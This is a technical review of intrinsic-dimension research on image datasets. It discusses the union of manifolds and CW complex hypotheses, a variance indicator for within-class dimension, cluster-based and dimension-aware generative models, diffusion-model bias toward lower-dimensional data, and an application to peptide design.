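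The estimators compared in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) disagreed by a factor of ten on the dimension of the digit 1, so the available datasets are evidently not large or clean enough for the usual methods to agree. In theory, more data should settle the dimension quickly. The survey reports a proof that, for well-behaved manifolds, the best possible estimator's worst-case chance of error falls exponentially with the number of points.

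### Does the dimension vary within a class?

A single estimate per class makes sense only if the dimension is roughly constant within the class. Wang and Wang tested this by measuring how much $m_k$ varies from image to image. Some variation is inevitable. On a $d$-dimensional manifold with nearly constant density, $m_k$ is the average of $k-1$ independent exponential variables with mean $1/d$, so its variance is $1/((k-1)d^2)$. Their indicator compares the observed variance with this value:

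$$I_k = \frac{(k-1)\operatorname{Var}(m_k)}{\left(\mathbb{E}\,m_k\right)^2}.$$

The dimension cancels, so $I_k$ should be about 1 for any $d$. It is sensitive to small differences in dimension within a class. If half the points had dimension 9 and half had dimension 11, $I_{100}$ would be about 2.

They first applied it to artificial pictures of a rectangle and a disk. One number sets the rectangle's size and position, and another sets the disk's, so the pictures form a connected family of at most two dimensions. But if the disk is outside the frame or behind the rectangle, changing its number does not change the picture, and only one dimension remains. For 50,000 pictures from this family, $I_{100}$ was 17.25, and about 27% of the pictures had local estimates below 1.5.

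They then tested the classes of all six real collections, using 100 randomly chosen classes from ImageNet. $I_{100}$ was well above 1 for every class and lowest for MNIST, whose images have the fewest optional details. The same number of points from randomly generated ellipsoids, in spaces of similar ambient dimension, gave values near 1, so small samples alone do not explain the high values.

Wang and Wang suggest several causes. Part of an object may be hidden. A portrait may or may not include a moustache, which adds factors of variation when it is present. A distant bus may shrink to a few yellow pixels that show none of its details. To test such causes, they made pictures of a 2 and a 4 sliding sideways in separate rows, then changed one thing at a time:

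| Change to the pictures | $I_{10}$ | $I_{20}$ | $I_{50}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.26 |
| A rectangle can hide the 4 | 2.33 | 4.57 | 21.2 |
| The 2 can slide out of the picture | 1.94 | 2.97 | 5.59 |
| Half the pictures have an extra line | 1.50 | 1.67 | 2.34 |
| The lighting varies | 1.16 | 1.46 | 3.04 |
| The digits shrink at random | 1.57 | 2.11 | 3.44 |
| A narrower rectangle can hide part of the 4 | 1.12 | 1.54 | 5.26 |

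Every change raised the indicator, and hiding a whole digit raised it most.

They therefore proposed that each connected component is a CW complex, a shape built from cells of different dimensions glued together along their boundaries. A filled square, for example, has a two-dimensional interior, four one-dimensional edges and four corners. A kite with a string attached is another example, with a two-dimensional sail and a one-dimensional string. Each cell has its own smooth density, so an edge can hold a large share of the images. This hypothesis allows much more than the union of manifolds hypothesis does, so it is harder to refute.

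Uneven density can also raise $I_k$, so a high $I_k$ does not prove that the dimension changes. The proof that $I_k$ is near 1 requires the density to be nearly constant among a point's $k$ nearest neighbours. For CIFAR-100, Wang and Wang used 100 neighbours from a class of 500 images, and the density could easily vary over a region containing a fifth of the class. The ellipsoids do not rule this out, because their points were spread smoothly.

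Near-duplicates show how large the effect can be. Suppose a class has 20 dimensions everywhere, but one image in ten has a near-copy a hundred times closer than its hundredth neighbour. The near-copy adds $\log(100)/99 \approx 0.047$ to a mean log-ratio of about 0.05, which cuts that image's local estimate from 20 to about 10. $I_{100}$ for the class would be around 7. The last row of the table is a milder case. The narrow rectangle never hides the whole 4, so moving the digit should still change the picture at least slightly, yet $I_{50}$ rose to 5.26. Wang and Wang list such near-drops in dimension among their causes. A better test would keep $k$ fixed and add more images, because smooth unevenness would then matter less and less while a real difference in dimension would remain.

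Even a real difference need not contradict the formula for the support. A picture in which the rectangle just hides the disk is the limit of pictures in which a sliver of the disk still shows. The one-dimensional pictures therefore seem to form an edge of the two-dimensional surface, and Brown and colleagues' formula includes edges. An unusually large share of the probability lies on this edge, which lowers the pointwise dimension there without changing the support. Wang and Wang avoid this problem by restating the union hypothesis to require a continuous density on each manifold, which the original formula does not. They also assume that each natural-image class is one component. If a class were instead several components with different dimensions, the union hypothesis would predict a high $I_k$.

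Brown and colleagues named varying dimension within a component as a realistic case that their hypothesis does not cover. Hidden and optional objects make it very plausible for photographs, whatever the exact value of $I_k$. If so, the estimate for a class is a pooled figure weighted towards the class's simplest images. Two classes whose most complex images have the same dimension could then get different estimates just because objects are hidden more often in one of them.

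## Using the hypothesis in generative models and classifiers

If images lie on separate pieces of different dimension, a model designed for that structure should outperform one that ignores it. The class models in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* only partly test this. They need labels, which many image collections lack, and they all use codes of the same size. Brown and colleagues therefore tried replacing the labels with clusters and letting the code size vary between pieces. They also tried using the estimated dimensions to train a classifier.

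### Choosing the pieces without labels

They used agglomerative clustering, which starts with every image in its own cluster and keeps merging two clusters until a chosen number remains. Ward's criterion merges the pair that adds least to the total squared distance between the images and the means of their clusters. For clusters $A$ and $B$ with means $m_A$ and $m_B$, the increase is

$$\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert m_A - m_B\rVert^2.$$

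This rule penalizes merging two large clusters, so the final clusters tend not to differ too much in size. Brown and colleagues stopped at ten clusters for every dataset, even CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Stopping anywhere between 7 and 15 clusters made little difference.

They also tried single linkage, which merges the two clusters containing the closest pair of images. This rule should suit the hypothesis better, because if the gaps between pieces are wider than the gaps between neighbouring images within a piece, it assembles each piece completely before joining any two. But it produced clusters of very unequal size, and the models trained on them did very badly. Probably some unusual images are further from their nearest neighbour than one class is from the next, so they stay in tiny clusters while whole classes merge. This suggests that the collections are too small for the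 gaps to be visible in pixel distances. It does not refute the hypothesis, because more images would bring neighbours within a piece closer together without closing a real gap between pieces.

Ward's criterion forms compact clusters whether or not there are gaps between them. It would divide even a continuous series of images into ten compact groups, so an improvement from using its clusters is not evidence that the support is disconnected.

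The table compares the single model with a separate model for each cluster and with one model that receives the cluster number as an extra input. The scores are mean FIDs over three runs (lower is better).

| Collection | WAE, single | WAE, one per cluster | WAE, cluster as input | VAE, single | VAE, one per cluster | VAE, cluster as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 110.7 | 84.9 | 92.3 |
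| FMNIST | 51.2 | 35.3 | 40.9 | 100.1 | 106.9 | 105.2 |
| SVHN | 89.8 | 97.6 | 54.1 | 93.2 | 173.7 | 100.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 139.2 | 140.7 | 213.8 | 220.8 | 218.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 134.3 | 259.5 | 198.4 | 217.8 | 260.9 |

With Wasserstein autoencoders, separate cluster models did better than the single model on every collection except SVHN, where the single model's standard error of 12.2 makes the difference inconclusive. With variational autoencoders (VAEs), they did worse on every collection except MNIST. Brown and colleagues describe the cluster models as better than the alternatives or competitive with them, which overstates how well the cluster VAEs did. Separate VAEs did well when the groups were classes, so the clusters are probably the cause of the poor results.

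Which way of using the clusters works better depends on the dataset. A single model with the cluster number as input did much better than separate models on SVHN, but much worse on CIFAR-100. It may have done better on SVHN because it learns from all the images, so it has to learn what the clusters have in common only once. Brown and colleagues suggest letting the separate models share some parameters, which might combine the advantages of both.

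Noise drawn from a mixture of ten Gaussians, like ordinary Gaussian noise, cannot produce separate pieces. Using the mixture in VAEs changed FID by no more than about two points. In Wasserstein autoencoders it made the images far worse, raising FID on MNIST from 19.1 to 152.7, probably because training failed.

### Choosing the dimension of each piece

A model's dimension matters because of a failure called manifold overfitting. Suppose the data lie on a line in the plane, and a model spreads its probability around the line with standard deviation $\sigma$. The density at the data points is proportional to $1/\sigma$, so it grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks, even if the model distributes probability incorrectly along the line. For a $d$-dimensional manifold in $D$ dimensions, the density grows as $\sigma^{d-D}$. Maximum-likelihood training can therefore keep increasing the likelihood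 without learning the distribution. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues proved that high-dimensional likelihoods are unavoidably unstable on such data.

A two-step model avoids the problem by training an autoencoder to compress the images, then training a second model on the codes. If the length of the codes equals the intrinsic dimension of the data, the codes fill their space and the likelihood behaves normally. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues showed that two-step models can also be seen as approximately minimising the Wasserstein distance to the data. Their result covers latent diffusion models, which run a diffusion model on an autoencoder's codes.

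If the codes have too many dimensions, they lie on a lower-dimensional surface, and manifold overfitting can return in the second step. Under the union of manifolds hypothesis, each piece should therefore have its own code size. For the toy dataset of a square and a curve, Brown and colleagues clustered the points, estimated dimensions of 2 and 1, and trained a two-step model on each cluster. These models reproduced both the separation and the dimensions, whereas a pair of ordinary VAEs had reproduced only the separation.

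On real images, they combined a VAE with a normalizing flow:

| Collection | Single model | Per class, shared dimension | Per class, own dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 119.7 ± 2.6 | 76.9 ± 1.1 | 74.5 ± 0.3 |
| FMNIST | 140.8 ± 3.2 | 86.6 ± 0.9 | 85.2 ± 1.2 |
| SVHN | 112.5 ± 0.4 | 87.7 ± 0.8 | 92.4 ± 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 216.4 ± 1.3 | 198.8 ± 2.6 | 201.4 ± 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 204.0 ± 0.7 | 189.5 ± 0.9 | 188.1 ± 2.2 |

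Separate models per class beat the single model on all five collections. These are the only results in the paper where splitting CIFAR-100 by class clearly helps, though this comparison has no random-label control. But giving each class its own dimension made no reliable difference. It did slightly better on three collections and slightly worse on two, and only the gain on MNIST exceeds two standard errors. (The appendix describes the shared dimension both as the estimate for the whole collection and as 20.)

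Brown and colleagues explain this negative result by the rate $\sigma^{d-D}$. For a class of 20 dimensions among colour images with 3,072 values, $D-d$ is 3,052, so halving $\sigma$ multiplies the density by $2^{3052}$ and raises the log-likelihood by about 2,100. If the code has 30 numbers when 20 would be enough, halving $\sigma$ multiplies the density of the codes by only $2^{10}$ and raises the log-likelihood by about 7. An error of ten dimensions may therefore have little effect before training ends.

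This is plausible, but manifold overfitting may not have been a serious problem in these experiments. The single two-step model scored worse than the plain VAE on all five collections, although two-step models are meant to correct this problem. Brown and colleagues had also fixed the noise level in the VAE's decoder, which prevents its density from growing without limit.

Another experiment tested whether larger differences in dimension matter. It used the golden retriever pictures from BigGAN, half of them generated with all 120 inputs free and half with only one. Each half had its own two-step model, this time a Wasserstein autoencoder combined with a normalizing flow. In one version, both models used codes of 5 numbers, the dimension estimated from the pooled pictures. In the other, the codes had 22 numbers for the first half and 3 for the second, the dimensions estimated separately. The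 second version had a much better FID. Its advantage shrank when the experiment was repeated with three and then five free inputs in the simpler half.

However, the advantage may have little to do with manifold overfitting. A code of 5 numbers is slightly too large for the simple half but far too small for the complex half, whose autoencoder must discard much of the variation. More free inputs in the simple half should raise the pooled estimate, so the complex half's autoencoder would also discard less. Giving both halves 22 numbers would test this explanation. If that worked as well as separate dimensions, it would be enough to avoid codes that are too small, without choosing a dimension for each class.

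### Classifying the harder classes

Pope and colleagues found that image datasets of higher intrinsic dimension are harder to classify. Brown and colleagues then checked whether the same is true of classes within a dataset. They trained three standard classifiers on CIFAR-100 and compared the accuracy on each class with the class's estimated dimension. They left out the usual random alterations to the training images because these might change the dimension.

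The correlations between a class's estimated dimension and its accuracy were −0.243 for VGG-19, −0.269 for ResNet-18 and −0.274 for ResNet-34, averaged over five runs. The average p-values were all below 0.02, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But dimension accounts for only about 6% to 8% of the variance in accuracy between classes. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, since each class has only 100 test images and its measured accuracy can easily be off by five percentage points. The relationship also may not be causal. For example, cluttered backgrounds could both raise a class's estimated dimension and make its objects harder to recognise.

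Brown and colleagues then tried to improve ResNet-18 by making it pay more attention to the classes of higher dimension. Normally, an image adds $-\log p$ to the training loss, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. They multiplied this term by a weight for the class:

$$\omega_\ell = L\,\frac{\hat d_\ell}{\sum_{j=1}^{L}\hat d_j},$$

where $L$ is the number of classes and $\hat d_\ell$ is the estimated dimension of class $\ell$. The weights average 1, so a class with a dimension 20% above the average counts 1.2 times.

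Accuracy rose from 61.38% ± 0.17 to 61.77% ± 0.20 over five runs. Brown and colleagues call the gain marginal but significant because the error bars do not overlap. If the bars are standard errors, as in the paper's tables of FID scores, that reasoning is wrong. The difference of 0.39 points would be about 1.5 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. If the bars are standard deviations, the difference would be about 3.3 times its standard error and much more convincing. Even then, testing weights based directly on each class's error rate would help show whether dimension adds anything beyond favouring the difficult classes.

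### Diffusion models and mixed dimensions

Diffusion models handle separated data better than the older models do, but a mixture of dimensions might still cause problems. Wang and Wang tested this with pictures that contain a handwritten 2, 4, 6 and 8, one in each quarter. Only the 8 varied in 5,000 simple pictures, while all four digits varied in 5,000 complex ones. The simple pictures are special cases of the complex ones, so the two sets are not separate.

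They trained one diffusion model on each set and a third on the mixture, with each picture used about equally often in both cases. They also trained a classifier, which separated held-out pictures from the two sets without error and put every picture generated by the separately trained models in the right set. But it classified 55.84% of the 10,000 pictures generated by the model trained on the mixture as simple, although the training data were evenly balanced.

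The excess of 584 pictures is about twelve standard deviations, so sampling error cannot explain it. But all the pictures came from one trained model, and another training run might give a different proportion. Repeating the training several times would show how consistent the bias is.

Wang and Wang's explanation starts from the network's task in a diffusion model, which is to predict the noise in a noisy picture. Suppose half of the data lie on a line and the other half are spread over a plane containing it. Far from the line, the network can detect noise that pushes a point off the plane, but not noise that moves it within the plane, because the new position is about as likely as the old one. Its best prediction for directions within the plane is therefore close to zero. Close to the line, most noisy points started on the line, so the network should also predict the noise that moved them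 away from it within the plane.

Wang and Wang proved that, when the remaining noise has a small standard deviation $s$, the sideways prediction is at most of order $s$ over much of the plane but of order 1 near the line. With $s = 0.01$, the squares of these values are about 0.0001 and 1. Training minimises squared error, so a network with limited capacity or training time reduces its error much more by learning the part near the line. They argue that the network therefore neglects the extra dimensions of the complex data.

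They suggest that this is why image generators often draw hands badly, since a hand adds many factors of variation to a portrait only when it is visible. But their experiment does not reproduce this fault. The mixed model made too few complex pictures, but those it did make had local dimension estimates similar to those of the originals. A generator that draws six fingers includes the complex feature but gets the details wrong. Curvature is another possible cause. *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which assumes a single manifold of constant dimension, mentions distorted fingers as a reason to study how a manifold's curvature affects diffusion models.

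A theorem by Alieva, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis*, fits the four-digit result better. They proved that a diffusion model's samples converge to the data manifold even if the learned score has a large relative error, up to just under 50% in the usual continuous-time version. The samples may still have the wrong distribution on the manifold, which resembles Wang and Wang's finding of acceptable pictures in the wrong proportions. The theorem does not strictly cover their mixture, because it assumes that the data has the same intrinsic dimension throughout and a bounded density on the manifold.

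### Models for manifolds that cross

Martinez and colleagues studied how well generative models can learn a union of manifolds that may cross. They assume that there are finitely many pieces, each smooth, compact and without edges, and that each holds a fixed share of the probability, with a density bounded above and below. The data may also contain Gaussian noise. For a diffusion model trained on $n$ noiseless samples, they proved that the expected error in Wasserstein distance is at most of order

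$$n^{-1/2} + \sum_k n^{-\frac{\alpha_k+1}{2\alpha_k+d_k}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $d_k$ is the dimension of piece $k$ and $\alpha_k$ measures how smooth its density is. The ambient dimension does not appear in the exponents. Each piece contributes an error of the same form as the one Zhang and colleagues derived for a single manifold, so crossings do not slow the rate. If the densities are equally smooth, the piece of highest dimension dominates the error. With $\alpha = 1$, halving the error takes about 64 times as much data for a piece of 10 dimensions and about 2,000 times as much for one of 20.

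This theorem also allows one piece to lie inside another, as Wang and Wang's simple pictures lie among the complex ones. If those pictures satisfy the theorem's other assumptions, enough data and a well enough trained network would remove the bias. Wang and Wang likewise attribute the bias to a limited training budget.

Near a crossing, the piece of lowest dimension determines the direction in which a diffusion model moves a sample at the end of denoising. The score of the whole distribution is a weighted average of the scores of the pieces:

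$$\nabla \log p(x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\,\nabla\log p_k(x),$$

where $w_k(x)$ is the probability that the noisy point $x$ came from piece $k$. As in the FLIPD method, noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ makes the density near a $d$-dimensional piece proportional to $\sigma^{-(D-d)}$. Where a line crosses a plane, the ratio of the line's density to the plane's therefore grows as $1/\sigma$. Every tenfold reduction in noise makes the line ten times more dominant, and a point equally close to both moves towards the line. This is not a bias in itself, because the line really does have more probability concentrated there, and a model with the exact score would still produce both pieces in the right proportions.

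Martinez and colleagues encountered a form of manifold overfitting in models trained by maximum likelihood. Their convergence guarantee for a mixture of VAEs requires that the pieces cross at an angle and that the noise in the data not shrink too fast as $n$ grows. With too little noise, the likelihood becomes extremely large near the manifolds and training is unstable, so they add noise to the data. Diffusion models do not need this step because their training already adds noise.

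In the practical version, each VAE has an assigned dimension, and another network assigns each data point to a VAE. A penalty pushes a VAE with dimension $d$ to preserve variation in $d$ directions and suppress it in the rest. On 3,000 points from an intersecting circle and plane, the mixture of VAEs sorted the points correctly except near the intersections. On 3,000 points from a helix and a rolled-up sheet in 15 dimensions, a diffusion model recovered the noiseless distribution more accurately than the mixture when the noise was below about 0.15. The mixture did better above that level because it also estimates the data without the noise, whereas a diffusion model learns to reproduce the noisy data.

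The mixture is harder to use than a single VAE because the user has to choose the number of VAEs and their dimensions, and balance several penalties so that training does not collapse. Martinez and colleagues tested it on artificial shapes, and their examples of real data come from simulations of molecules, so it is unclear how well it would work on photographs.

### Varying dimension in peptides

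Researchers have also used the idea of varying dimension to design peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. In *PepCompass*, Możejko, Bielecki and colleagues (2026) searched the code space of a generative model for peptides that kill bacteria. They found that in two existing models the decoder does not respond to changes in every direction of the code space, so the local dimension is lower than the dimension of the code. Their method keeps only the directions in which the decoder's output changes by more than a chosen threshold, and recomputes them after each step of the search. It also uses these directions to suggest which amino acids to replace.

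In laboratory tests, all four initial peptides found by the method were active against bacteria, as were all 25 peptides it then optimised. This is an impressive result, but the method also uses predictions of antimicrobial activity to guide the search, so it is unclear from the success rate alone how much the varying dimension contributed. The method defines a local surface around every code, and neighbouring surfaces can overlap, so it does not depend on separate pieces.
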